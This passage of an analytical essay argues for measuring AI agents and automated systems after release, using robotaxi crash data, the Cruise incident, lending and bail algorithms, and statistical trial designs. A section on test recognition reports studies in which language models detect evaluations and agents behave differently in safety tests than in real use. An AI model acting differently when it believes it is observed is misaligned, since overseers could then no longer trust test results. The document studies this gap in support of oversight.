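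Waymo passed 275 million miles in about July 2026. *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (El Español, 2026) reports that it drives 50 million miles a quarter, and at that rate it had driven roughly 350 million by early December. But at least two people have died in crashes involving its driverless cars. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of waiting vehicles that included an empty Waymo. That September, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo and was then hit by another car. Neither death seems to have been the Waymo's fault, but the human fatality rate also counts crashes in which the driver was not at fault, so Waymo has not yet driven far enough to pass Kalra and Paddock's test.

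A local comparison is more favourable to Waymo. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on roads other than motorways, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. To show a lower rate than that, a fleet with two fatal crashes would need to have driven about 286 million miles, and one with three about 352 million. Waymo is close to the required mileage or past it, although the human figure includes faster roads than those its cars mostly used. Waymo says it has too few miles to judge deaths separately.

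### The federal crash-reporting order

Much of this evidence exists because NHTSA has required crash reports since 2021. The current rules, in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), apply to the companies named in the order and to crashes on public roads in which the automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. A car can count as involved without touching anything, for example if its braking allegedly contributed to a collision between two other cars.

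For driverless cars there are two deadlines:

- Within five days of learning of the crash, if somebody died or went to hospital, an airbag opened, a tow truck removed a vehicle, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user.
- By the 15th of the following month, if the crash was less severe but probably caused more than $1,000 of damage. Cheaper crashes also count if the automated car was the only vehicle involved or hit something itself.

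A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a fine of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, and up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. The order was issued in April 2025 and expires three years later.

The earlier versions required reports of even trivial contact, often from several companies for the same incident. Teoh and colleagues had to reduce 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents before their analysis. The 2025 version eliminates many of the trivial and duplicate reports, but it also loses some information. If another driver bumps a robotaxi from behind and causes $800 of damage, the company doesn't have to report it, even if a passenger has a sore neck afterward. Such bumps could indicate that robotaxis brake in ways other drivers don't expect. Waymo takes its injury crashes from these reports, so its newer figures could miss a few minor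 injuries.

The order's most serious gap is mileage. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* states that companies need not reveal how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. Without that information nobody can calculate a crash rate, so the IIHS could compare only Waymo with human drivers. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep their description of a crash confidential, and some descriptions in the public file are completely blacked out. Teoh and colleagues want monthly mileage for each location and standard codes for damage. They warn that reading every description by hand will become unworkable as fleets grow.

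The data are even worse for driver-assistance systems, which need an attentive driver, because the cars belong to private owners and a manufacturer may never learn of a crash. In June, Senator Markey's office (2026) wrote to NHTSA that Tesla's safety claims for its Full Self-Driving system had exposed "dangerous gaps" in the agency's data.

### Failures that testing did not catch

#### The Cruise collision

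On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her in front of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over, so the car drove on for about 20 feet with the woman trapped underneath.

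Pulling over made the injury worse because the software had failed to recognise that there was a person under the car. The manoeuvre is sensible after most minor collisions because it clears the road, but a human driver would probably have got out to look.

Cruise's staff met regulators the next day. According to a 2024 report by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise, the staff tried to play a video of the whole event over a poor internet connection and did not mention the dragging. The company's first written reports to NHTSA also omitted it. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. In 2024 Cruise paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine, admitting that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis that December.

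The reporting order made the omission punishable but did not prevent it. Regulators could establish what had happened only because the car had recorded it.

#### Fire engines and ambulances

By the summer of 2023, San Francisco's fire department had logged dozens of cases of robotaxis getting in its way. The problem persisted three years later. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) describes a letter that NHTSA (2026) sent to the developers of driverless cars on 8 July. The agency had found a "clear pattern" of cars driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, and failing to respond to flares, smoke or traffic cones. Local media reported that in late May a Waymo in Dallas partly blocked the route of fire engines heading to a burning apartment building.

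A robotaxi that blocks a fire engine can cause a death without any collision. Nobody has measured how much delay robotaxis cause, or compared it with the delay from human drivers who fail to move aside. NHTSA called the blocking a "functional insufficiency" and summoned the companies to meetings. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the federal government is also working on safety requirements for how automated cars behave on the road.

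#### School buses

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped with their lights flashing, which is illegal because children may be crossing. The Austin school district counted 19 cases by late November and said that at least five had happened after Waymo reported updating its software. In December, Waymo recalled 3,067 cars to update their software. Federal investigators were still examining the problem in July 2026.

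Cameras on the buses supplied much of the evidence. The cars hit nobody in these cases, so the crash-reporting order would not have revealed the pattern. The miles driven past those buses count as crash-free miles, which improves Waymo's record in the comparison with human drivers.

#### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation first. So many requests came at once that staff could not answer promptly, and cars waited in the road. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

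A test of one car at one traffic light that had lost power would probably have gone well. But suppose a company runs 1,000 cars, each car requests help once an hour, and each request takes one staff member a minute. Seventeen staff could just keep up. If a power cut makes every car request help every five minutes, the company needs 200 staff. With only 17, the queue grows by 183 requests a minute.

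 Waymo said afterwards that it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively.

### One fault in many cars, and one repair

Human drivers make mistakes more or less independently. If 1,000 of them each have a 1% chance of freezing at a dark signal, about ten will freeze, few enough for city traffic to get around, and more than 25 almost never will. Suppose instead that 1,000 cars run the same software, and there is a 1% chance that it contains a fault that stops every car at such a signal. The average is still ten, but usually no cars stop, and in the rare case all 1,000 do. Trading programs can set off a chain reaction by responding to one another, but cars with a shared fault can fail together without interacting.

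In Phoenix in December 2023, a Waymo car misjudged the path of a pickup being towed at an odd angle and hit it. A few minutes later, a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Two human drivers would be unlikely to make the same mistake, but the second car was running the same software as the first and met the same situation. Waymo updated its fleet and later issued a recall for 444 cars.

The same uniformity makes repairs fast. NHTSA opened an investigation of Avride, another developer, in May 2026 after 16 crashes, all with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* reports that the company recalled 223 vehicles in August because older software could make them change lanes without yielding. It planned to update all of them by the end of the month. Nobody can correct a bad habit in 223 human drivers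 that quickly. But an update works only if the engineers have understood the fault, as the Austin school bus incidents showed, and it can introduce a new fault in every car at once.

Cumulative crash rates can hide a new fault. Waymo's comparison combines all its software versions. If a recent version had doubled the injury-crash rate over ten million miles, it would have added about seven crashes to the total of 183, and the overall rate would have risen only from 0.67 to 0.70 per million miles. Separate figures for each version would show the change sooner, though with wider confidence intervals.

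### Smoother traffic

Automated cars could also make traffic flow better for everyone. Stop-and-go waves often form without an accident or a bottleneck. One driver brakes slightly, the next reacts late and brakes harder, and the braking spreads back through the traffic until somebody stops.

In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, Stern and colleagues (2018) put more than 20 cars on a circular track in Arizona. Stop-and-go waves appeared when people drove all of the cars. The researchers then had one car hold a steady speed close to the average, and the waves mostly disappeared. Fuel use across all the cars fell by up to about 40%.

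The controlled car works as a buffer. If the car ahead alternates between ten seconds at 10 metres a second and ten seconds standing still, its average speed is 5 metres a second. A car that follows at a constant 5 metres a second lets the gap grow by 50 metres, then closes it again, and never has to stop. On a motorway, other drivers may move into that gap, which they cannot do on a single-lane track.

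The CIRCLES consortium, a group of universities and companies, tested traffic smoothing on a motorway near Nashville in November 2022. It sent 100 cars with modified cruise control into the morning rush hour, with people at the wheel. The researchers estimated fuel savings of roughly 15% to 20% for traffic near the controlled cars. They inferred this partly from how fuel use varied with distance behind those cars, which is weaker evidence than comparing randomly chosen days with and without the system. Smoothing requires software written for that purpose, so an ordinary robotaxi fleet won't necessarily smooth traffic.

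### More travel

A self-driving car makes travel less tiring and can run errands alone. Harb and colleagues simulated this by giving people chauffeurs. In their first experiment (2018), 13 people in the San Francisco Bay Area had up to 60 hours of free chauffeur service over a week. The researchers tracked their travel that week and in the weeks before and after. Vehicle miles rose by 83%, and participants took more long trips and more evening trips. They also sent the chauffeur out without them.

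A later experiment covered 43 households in the Sacramento area for one or two weeks each. Vehicle miles rose by 60%, and trips with no household member on board accounted for over half of the increase. Public transport trips fell by about 70%.

The experiments used small samples of volunteers who knew the chauffeur would soon leave. Some may have saved errands for the free week, while others might have changed their habits more if they had had a year to adjust. The experiments also simulate owning a self-driving car, whereas robotaxi passengers pay for each ride, which discourages extra trips.

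However, robotaxis add empty miles. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars drove nearly half their miles in California without a passenger in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, a ten-mile ride averages almost 20 miles of driving. Human taxi drivers also drive empty miles between passengers, but people driving their own cars usually don't.

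More travel would reduce the safety benefit but not necessarily cancel it. If miles rose by 60% and injury crashes per mile fell by 82%, total injury crashes would still fall by 71%. Waymo says travel would have to grow by over 80% before crashes increased, but its reported crash rate implies a much higher threshold of about 5.6 Waymo miles for each human-driven mile replaced. Extra travel could more easily cancel the benefits for fuel use and congestion. Even if smoothing saved 20% of the fuel on every mile, 60% more miles would raise total fuel use by 28%.

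This arithmetic assumes that automated cars replace human-driven ones. A robotaxi ride that replaces a bus journey or a walk puts another car on the road and adds to the existing crash risk. Mileage alone cannot distinguish these cases, so somebody would have to find out how the passengers would otherwise have travelled.

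## Why testing before release is not enough, and the objections

The case for monitoring AI agents after release has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Some effects arise only when many people or machines interact.
2. Releasing an agent changes the setting in which its makers tested it.
3. Some effects take years to appear.
4. Some effects are too thinly spread for any one person to notice.
5. Tests before release involve a limited number of people and machines, in a setting the testers choose, for a limited time.
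6. Therefore tests before release will miss some effects, and complaints after release will miss some of those. To find them, somebody has to measure what the agent does in use.

Thinly spread effects matter to the argument because they rule out a cheaper policy, which is to release an agent and wait for complaints.

### Do the premises hold?

The Flash Crash of 2010 is a clear example of an effect that needs many participants, since prices collapsed even though the trading programs did roughly what their owners intended. Rahwan and colleagues write that interactions between agents can produce behaviour that is "impossible to predict with precision", which leaves room for rough predictions. Researchers can test agents together in a simulated market before release, but they have to guess which other agents will be trading and how people will respond. A simulation can therefore show that an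 effect is possible, but not how often it will occur or how large it will be.

In an experiment in Kenya, participants used their phones differently once an algorithm's output affected their pay. Old phone records could not have revealed this, but the small trial did. Realistic trials can catch some of the ways people adapt, but they will miss changes made by people outside the trial, such as legislators who later give a score a new purpose.

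Some effects emerge slowly. Kentucky's bail reform faded as judges returned to their old habits, so a six-month trial would have exaggerated what it achieved. Slow effects are also the hardest to attribute. Laws, prices and the agent itself may all change over five years, so monitoring can reveal a trend without showing what caused it.

Coots and colleagues found in a lending audit that women paid more than their risk warranted, which no borrower could have discovered from her own loan. Small trials also miss small effects. Suppose an agent raises the rate of some harm from 10 to 11 per 1,000 people. A trial with 1,000 people would produce one extra case on average, but the total typically varies by about three by chance. Among ten million users, there would be 10,000 extra cases, far more than the typical chance variation of about 300.

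*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) proposes pooling people's own accounts of AI systems to reveal unintended consequences for society. This would help when many people each notice something odd and dismiss it as a fluke, but it would not have helped the women in the lending audit, because they had nothing odd to report.

The premise about tests describes common practice, but it has exceptions. The policing trials in Los Angeles covered 510 days, although they studied software that officers were already using on patrol. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) says that most evaluation still happens before deployment, and that such evaluation can identify some kinds of failure but cannot fully anticipate behaviour in complex social settings. Stein and Dunlop (2024), in *Safe beyond sale*, give the example of testing a model with high-school exam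 questions, which cannot reveal its potential to harm society.

### Models that recognise tests

Another reason to doubt tests is that current language models often recognise them. As part of the work behind *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

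Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how agents on long tasks respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles. All six models in the study made the right decision less often in safety tests than in comparable real use. This is the opposite of the obvious worry, which is that a model behaves well only when it suspects a test.

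Knowing that it is being tested does not seem to be enough to change an agent's behaviour. When Hsu and Arnesen told an agent only that it was in an evaluation, its success rate did not change significantly. When they also told it the evaluation's purpose, its success rate changed substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the purpose they gave was correct. The gap between tests and real use was also largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose.

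Developers therefore cannot correct test results by assuming they are always too favourable. They need data from real use to find the size and direction of the error, and the comparison is only as reliable as the match between the test situations and the real ones. None of this applies to a credit score or a parole points table, because neither can detect that it is being tested.

### Critics had predicted some of the effects

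Critics of predictive policing warned of unequal targeting before anyone measured it, so ignorance was not the whole problem. Parvin and Pollock add that presuming ignorance can become an argument for gathering more data. In their composite conversation, an enthusiast for a traffic-control project says that its first phases will collect data on some of the critic's concerns, and that what to do about them is a matter for policy. Monitoring can similarly become a way to put off a decision.

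But a correct warning doesn't reveal how large an effect will be, and some warnings are wrong or right only in some places. Simulated patrols in Baltimore, for example, sometimes drifted towards White neighbourhoods. Developers could treat critics' warnings as hypotheses and, before release, publish them along with how they will measure each effect and what result would make them withdraw the agent. If an effect is both likely and serious, however, they already know enough to change the agent's design or not release it.

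### Collingridge's dilemma

Monitoring may also come too late. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the problem in 1980. Early on, society can still control a technology but doesn't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. He wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

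*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains why people learn about a technology's effects late. Young technologies are still changing, and their effects become evident only as people deploy them, expand them and build them into social and economic life. The argument for monitoring starts from almost the same observation. Monitoring can reveal these effects sooner, but it does not by itself make the technology easier to control.

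Suppose an agent wrongly refuses 50 people a month. The total number of people harmed is

50 × (months to discover the fault + months to correct it).

If discovery takes 24 months and correction takes 12, the agent harms 1,800 people. Better monitoring that finds the fault in six months reduces this to 900. With instant discovery, the agent would still harm 600, because correction takes a year. If the institution has kept its old procedure ready and can switch back within a month, finding the fault in six months reduces the number harmed to 350.

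Collingridge gave similar advice. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) notes that he himself criticised the dilemma and proposed ways to keep technology controllable. He recommended monitoring, continually searching for errors and choosing technologies that are easy to correct. Genus and Stirling object that people often reduce his approach to these steps. He also recommended keeping alternatives available, avoiding large fixed costs and favouring small units over a few huge ones. He wanted decisions to have a low "control cost", his term for the cost of applying a remedy if a decision proves mistaken.

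Software is easier to change than the power stations and irrigation schemes that Collingridge studied, because developers can often update it within weeks. The laws, contracts and habits that form around an agent are much harder to change. Louisiana's legislators would have to amend a statute to let prisoners with moderate risk scores apply for parole again, and updating the software cannot undo years already spent in prison.

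Monitoring can even seem to confirm a mistake. Collingridge described a "hedging circle" in energy planning, in which planners expand supply because they expect demand to grow, and demand then grows because consumers adjust to the larger supply. The forecast looks right, so the planners see no reason to consider smaller or more efficient systems. A credit score that causes some of the defaults it predicts can look accurate for the same reason. Detecting such a mistake requires comparing the result with an alternative, which is easier if somebody has kept one running.

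Collingridge wanted a say for affected people whom decision-makers usually exclude, but Genus and Stirling point out that he did not explain how to identify these people or how they could influence powerful institutions.

### A licence to release too early

A developer who promises to monitor an agent closely may feel free to test it less. Developers already have strong incentives to deploy quickly, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*. The promised monitoring may also be inadequate. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration included a plan for surveillance after deployment. The paper describes existing monitoring as often manual, sporadic and reactive.

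This is a reason to settle the monitoring plan before release. A regulator or customer could require the developer to specify who will measure what, how often, and which results would require stopping the agent. Release would then require a monitoring plan in addition to testing. Monitoring would still be a poor safeguard against faults that an ordinary test could have found, because the public would be harmed before the faults were found.

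### Cost, privacy and convenient measures

Monitoring costs money, and some kinds intrude on people's lives. Stein and Dunlop note that some AI companies already scan users' conversations to find state-backed hackers, and they warn that similar scanning by governments would limit political freedom. They mention the option of monitoring use only in high-risk industries and in businesses that deploy autonomous agents. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that techniques for making a model's outputs traceable could help assign responsibility for harm but need to be balanced against privacy.

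Much useful information is not personal. Robotaxi companies, for example, could publish their monthly mileage without revealing anything about passengers. Unequal treatment is harder to monitor, because comparing a lender's results for Black and White borrowers requires knowing or estimating their race. An independent body could hold such data and publish only totals, which would reduce the intrusion but not remove it. Whether the remaining intrusion is acceptable depends on the stakes, and a parole score justifies more of it than a dating app does.

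People also tend to measure what is easy to measure. Dating companies, for example, publish figures on likes but not on lasting couples. Even *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, excludes measurements of society-wide indicators "for tractability". A convenient measure can be worse than none if it falsely reassures people. Crash rates could do this for Waymo, because they don't include the times its cars illegally passed school buses.

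No set of measures will be complete, but developers can ask others to help choose them. Firefighters and school districts noticed problems with robotaxis that did not show up in crash statistics. Consulting such groups before deploying an agent would make the list of measures less convenient for the developer but probably more useful.

### Knowledge without power

Robotaxis were still blocking emergency crews in 2026, three years after San Francisco's fire department documented the problem. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that detecting a hazard may not remove it if nobody has usable authority to intervene.

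Experience in other industries supports this objection. According to Stein and Dunlop, incident reporting in healthcare works best when it comes with standard corrective actions. Transport safety boards, which monitor and investigate accidents, have sharply reduced deaths, but only in high-income countries. This suggests that investigations alone are not enough, though it doesn't prove that the power to enforce safety rules made the difference, because rich countries differ in many other ways.

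Monitoring can still help people obtain power they lack, because a court or legislature is more likely to act on a documented pattern than on a suspicion. Some safeguards also work before anyone recognises the danger. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* mentions enforced permissions and automatic containment, which can block some harmful actions without identifying every dangerous behaviour. Trading pauses similarly respond to a price movement whatever its cause.

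### Are people held to the same standard?

Few institutions monitor their human decision-makers as closely as advocates want to monitor AI agents, and this can distort the choice between people and AI. Suppose an algorithm wrongly refuses eight of every 100 loan applicants, and the loan officers it replaced wrongly refused 12. If only the algorithm's errors are public, the lender may come under pressure to bring back the officers, even though they made more errors. Rahwan and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners will sometimes have to trade off human biases against machine biases.

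One reason to monitor an agent more closely than a person is that a faulty program can make the same mistake in thousands of cases, while a loan officer's bad habits affect only that officer's applicants. Another is that agents can easily keep detailed records. But we also need to know how well people perform to tell whether an agent has made things better or worse. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang could assess bail judges' overrides only because they evaluated the judges as well as the algorithm. The objection is a persuasive argument for monitoring people too, but a much weaker one for not monitoring agents.

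### Staged release and prior approval

Monitoring is therefore necessary to learn of some effects. Preventing them also requires someone to act in time, so two other policies matter. In a staged release, a developer starts with few users and adds more if the results are acceptable. Under prior approval, a regulator must give permission before any release.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) compares staged field tests to clinical drug trials, which begin with small, controlled groups and gradually expand to uncover new risks. Keeping a stage small limits how many people a fault can harm, but it also makes rare harms easier to miss. If a harm strikes one user in 1,000, a stage with 10,000 users will almost certainly include a case. If it strikes one in 100,000, the chance is only about 10%, and the developer would need about 300,000 users to raise it to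 95%, and even then somebody would have to recognise the harm when it happened.

Staged release works least well against effects that depend on an agent's market share or take years to develop. Trading agents that handle 1% of trades may do no damage, but this is poor evidence of what would happen if they handled half. Each expansion is partly a new experiment, so monitoring has to continue after the last stage.

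A related policy is to give different users different versions of a model. In June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had additional safeguards that blocked high-risk tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 had the relevant safeguards lifted and went only to a small number of trusted partners. This policy reduces the risk of misuse, but a few expert partners are unlikely to encounter the effects that appear when millions of ordinary people use a model.

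Prior approval is the only one of these policies that can stop a harm before it reaches anyone, so it is most attractive when the harm is foreseeable and irreversible. Its weakness is that the regulator has to decide when the least is known, which is the early half of Collingridge's dilemma. A regulator who blocks an agent also never learns whether it would have been harmless or even beneficial, just as a lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid (the selective labels problem).

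Approval and monitoring can work together, but they conflict if a regulator treats permission as final, or if a developer offers monitoring as a reason to avoid seeking permission. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* calls evaluation before deployment necessary but argues for shifting the emphasis to staged deployment, live data, incident handling and recurrent authorisation. Under recurrent authorisation, a regulator could first permit a small release, then require the developer to apply again with evidence from actual use. If permission lapsed unless renewed, a developer that had failed to collect the evidence would have to stop.

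## How to measure an agent's effect on society

To measure an agent's effect on society, researchers need a record of each case, its later outcome, and an estimate of what would have happened without the agent. They have to start collecting data before release, because a baseline is hard to reconstruct afterwards.

### What to record

The table uses a loan application to show the minimum record an institution should keep for everyone eligible, including people whose cases staff decided without consulting the agent.

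| Item | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, as they stood on the day | Income, existing debts | Checking whether the applicants have changed |
| Model version and cutoff | Version 3.2, refuse above 9% | Finding faults that came with an update |
| Score and recommendation | 9.4%, refuse | Comparing people just above and below the cutoff |
| Other information the official had | Letter from a new employer | Accounting for reasons outside the score |
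| Final decision | Approve | Measuring what happened to the applicant |
| Override and reason | Yes, new job | Separating the official's errors from the agent's |
| Later outcome and its date | Repaid after 12 months | Testing the prediction and the decision |
| Baseline | Approvals and defaults in the two years before release | Estimating what would have happened anyway |

Evaluators who log only final decisions would blame or credit the algorithm for choices people made when they overrode it. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) cites evidence that most overrides by lenders are no better than random or favour groups that already have an advantage.

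Researchers also need to know what else the official saw. If judges release defendants for reasons missing from the record, the released and the jailed differ in ways that researchers can't adjust for. In the Utah bail trial described in *Triage Score*, the researchers had all the information available to the judges, which made a comparison of the judge alone, the judge with the score, and the score alone more plausible.

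### Outcomes for people the agent refused

A lender sees whether applicants repay only if it approves them, a problem known as selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that tests using only approved applicants therefore systematically misrepresent an algorithm's accuracy and fairness. The most direct remedy is to approve a few applicants at random. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) used data from Monedo, an online lender that did this with 1,967 applicants for small loans in Spain. Of these, 66% fell at least three months behind on their payments, compared with 39% of the 39,579 borrowers Monedo had approved in the normal way.

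Monedo historically approved 20–40% of applicants. If the two default rates apply to that whole period, between 73% and 84% of the people it refused would have defaulted. Most refusals were therefore justified, but roughly a fifth of those people would have repaid.

The random share can be small. Suppose a lender would normally refuse 10,000 applicants a year but approves a random 2% of them. If 150 of these 200 borrowers default, then between 69% and 81% of all 10,000 would probably have defaulted if they had received loans. The loans cost the lender money, and a default also hurts the borrower, so the loans should be small.

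Sometimes the outcome exists but the institution doesn't have it, for example when a hospital's former patients go elsewhere for treatment. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) shows that even unlimited records of the usual kind may not reveal how large a model's worst errors are, and that it helps to choose carefully which missing outcomes to look up. In an experiment that hid known loan repayments, recovering a well-chosen 16% of them removed a median of 61% of the remaining ambiguity, compared with 16% for a random selection of the same size. The calculation requires an assumption about how much the hidden cases can differ from the visible ones.

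A parole board cannot release dangerous prisoners by lottery, but it can follow people who leave prison when their sentences expire, as researchers did in New York, or compare lenient officials with strict ones. Trading firms have an easier task because they can track the price after rejecting a trade. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) uses this approach but cautions that the price might have been different had the trade gone ahead.

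### Random assignment

If researchers randomly choose which cases the agent affects, those cases otherwise differ from the rest only by chance. But a trial measures only the effect of what researchers randomised. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, researchers randomised whether a judge saw the risk assessment, so the trial does not directly measure what would happen if judges had to follow it.

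Researchers can also randomise predictions before release to test whether a prediction changes the outcome, as Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) propose in *Actions Have Consequences*. This is reasonable for film recommendations, but a random prediction about a patient or a borrower could do serious harm.

Small effects require large trials. Suppose an agent may raise the rate of some harm from p₁ = 10% to p₂ = 11%. Researchers want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real, and a 5% risk of a false alarm if it is not. Each group then needs

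n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

people, or about 14,700. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Detecting a rise to 10.5% would take about 58,000 people per group, and very rare harms such as road deaths need far more. Gower-Winter and Krempl's formula for the minimum number gives only about 7,200 for the rise to 11%, but a trial of that size would miss the effect about half the time.

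### When the agent also affects the comparison group

Even a large randomized trial can mislead if the agent affects people in the comparison group. Suppose a dating app tests a new ranking on half its users. Before the test, each half received 10,000 likes a week. The ranking makes the first half more prominent, so they now receive 11,000 likes and the others receive 9,000. The trial shows a 22% advantage, but the total is still 20,000 because the ranking only moved likes from one half to the other.

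A comparison can also underestimate an agent's effect. If a stalled robotaxi blocks a street, it delays every car behind it. Researchers who compared robotaxi passengers with other people on the same street would find similar delays and might conclude that robotaxis have no effect.

One solution is to randomise whole towns, so that most of the people who affect one another are in the same group. This requires more people, because those in the same town tend to have similar outcomes and each additional person adds less information. If researchers randomise clusters of 200 people and outcomes within a cluster have a correlation of 0.01, they must multiply the sample by

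1 + (200 − 1) × 0.01 = 2.99.

Detecting the rise from 10% to 11% now takes about 44,000 people per group, in 220 clusters. Larger clusters reduce the number needed, but with a correlation of 0.01 within clusters, each group needs nearly 150 clusters however many people live in each. A trial in six big cities therefore could not reliably detect this effect.

Researchers can also randomise by time period, for instance by choosing at random which days traffic software is switched on. They should leave a gap after each switch so that the previous period's effects can fade. The method suits studies of traffic jams, but not of credit histories or habits, which take years to form.

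A third option is to vary how many people the agent reaches. If it serves nobody in some towns, 25% of people in others and 75% in the rest, researchers can compare the people it does not serve across all the towns. Any difference between them is a spillover. None of these designs works well for a national stock market, because researchers cannot divide it into separate markets. They have to rely more on simulations and on reconstructing events such as the Flash Crash.

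### Staggered rollout

When an agent reaches different places at different times, the places that don't have it yet can serve as a comparison group. Suppose the rate of some harm rises from 10% to 13% in counties that adopt an agent in January, and over the same months rises from 10% to 12% in counties that will adopt it in July. The estimated effect is the difference between the two increases, one percentage point. The study of small banks that automated during the pandemic used a similar comparison.

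This estimate assumes that the harm would have risen equally in both groups without the agent. Baseline records can show whether the two groups were following the same trend before January, but not whether they would have continued to. The assumption may be wrong if, for example, places with worsening problems adopt the agent first. A developer that cannot release an agent everywhere at once can avoid this problem with little extra work by choosing the order of release at random.

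Effects that grow over time can bias comparisons between early and late adopters. Suppose the agent raises harm by one point in its first six months and by a total of three points after that. When the July counties adopt it, their harm rises by one point, while harm in the January counties rises by another two. Comparing these changes would make the agent appear to reduce harm by one point. Researchers should therefore compare adopters only with places that do not yet have the agent, which becomes impossible once every place has it.

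Developers can keep a comparison group by never using the agent on a small share of people. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes such hold-out sets as a source of unbiased data for retraining, and they would also provide a lasting baseline. A hold-out set becomes hard to justify once the agent clearly helps people.

### Just above and below a cutoff

A lender that refuses everyone with a predicted risk above 9% treats applicants at 8.9% and 9.1% very differently, although they are nearly alike. If bankruptcies jump at the cutoff, the refusals are probably the cause. Comparing applicants just above and below a cutoff is called regression discontinuity. It requires no experiment, only the original scores and an outcome that exists on both sides, such as bankruptcy. Repayment would not work here because refused applicants have no loan to repay.

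Medical researchers also use the method. *Regression Discontinuity Approaches to Evaluate Threshold-Guided Interventions in Observational Studies* (Cattaneo and Titiunik, 2025) cites a study of whether a type of scan that uses contrast dye affects the kidneys. The study relied on a threshold in the blood test doctors use when they suspect a clot in the lung.

The comparison fails if people can adjust their scores to land on the side they prefer. It also applies only to people near the cutoff, so the lender could not use it to learn what happens to applicants with a 30% risk. And it leaves out the effects of having a cutoff at all. Borrowers who know about the cutoff may pay off a credit card to get below 9%, which changes who is on each side. *Evaluating Threshold Policies in Randomized Threshold Designs* (2026) separates this response from the effect of the decision, but finds that measuring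 the response requires further assumptions even when the threshold is varied at random.

Scores that are updated frequently need particular care. Many hospitals recalculate a patient's risk throughout the stay and alert staff when it crosses a threshold. A patient's highest score shows whether they triggered an alert, but it is also partly a result of the alert, because the treatment that follows can keep the score from rising further. *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2026) examines the problem this creates when analysts compare patients by their highest score. If the hospital keeps every score and the time it was calculated, researchers can instead use the first score, which no alert has influenced. This makes the comparison weaker, because some patients who start just below the threshold will cross it later.

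### Matched applicants and test accounts

Outsiders can test an agent by submitting applications that differ in only one respect, such as a name that suggests the applicant's race. Suppose testers submit 1,000 matched pairs to a lender's agent. The agent treats both applicants the same in 910 pairs, approves only the first in 60 and approves only the second in 30. If the name made no difference, the 90 unequal pairs would split roughly evenly, and a split at least this uneven would happen by chance only about once in 500 tests.

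A matched audit provides good evidence of unequal treatment, but it can miss unequal effects. It would probably have missed the overcharging of women that Coots and colleagues found, because the lender did not use gender and would have offered the same price to a man and a woman with identical files. Testers also cannot observe later outcomes such as repayment, because no real loan is made.

Testers can study a dating app or another ranking service by creating accounts that differ in one feature and recording which profiles each account sees. They also need some identical accounts, because rankings vary by chance and this variation could look like discrimination. Test accounts may behave unlike real users, and they can waste the time of people who try to contact them.

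### Alarms for drift

An agent that performed well in a trial can get worse later because of drift, a change in the cases it handles or in how those cases relate to the outcome. In a paper on AI in healthcare, cited in Rao and colleagues' guide for NIST, Dolin and colleagues recommend statistical tests in stages. The first checks whether the data have changed since release. If they have, the second checks whether performance has fallen by more than a limit set in advance. The next step is to find the groups of patients with the largest decline.

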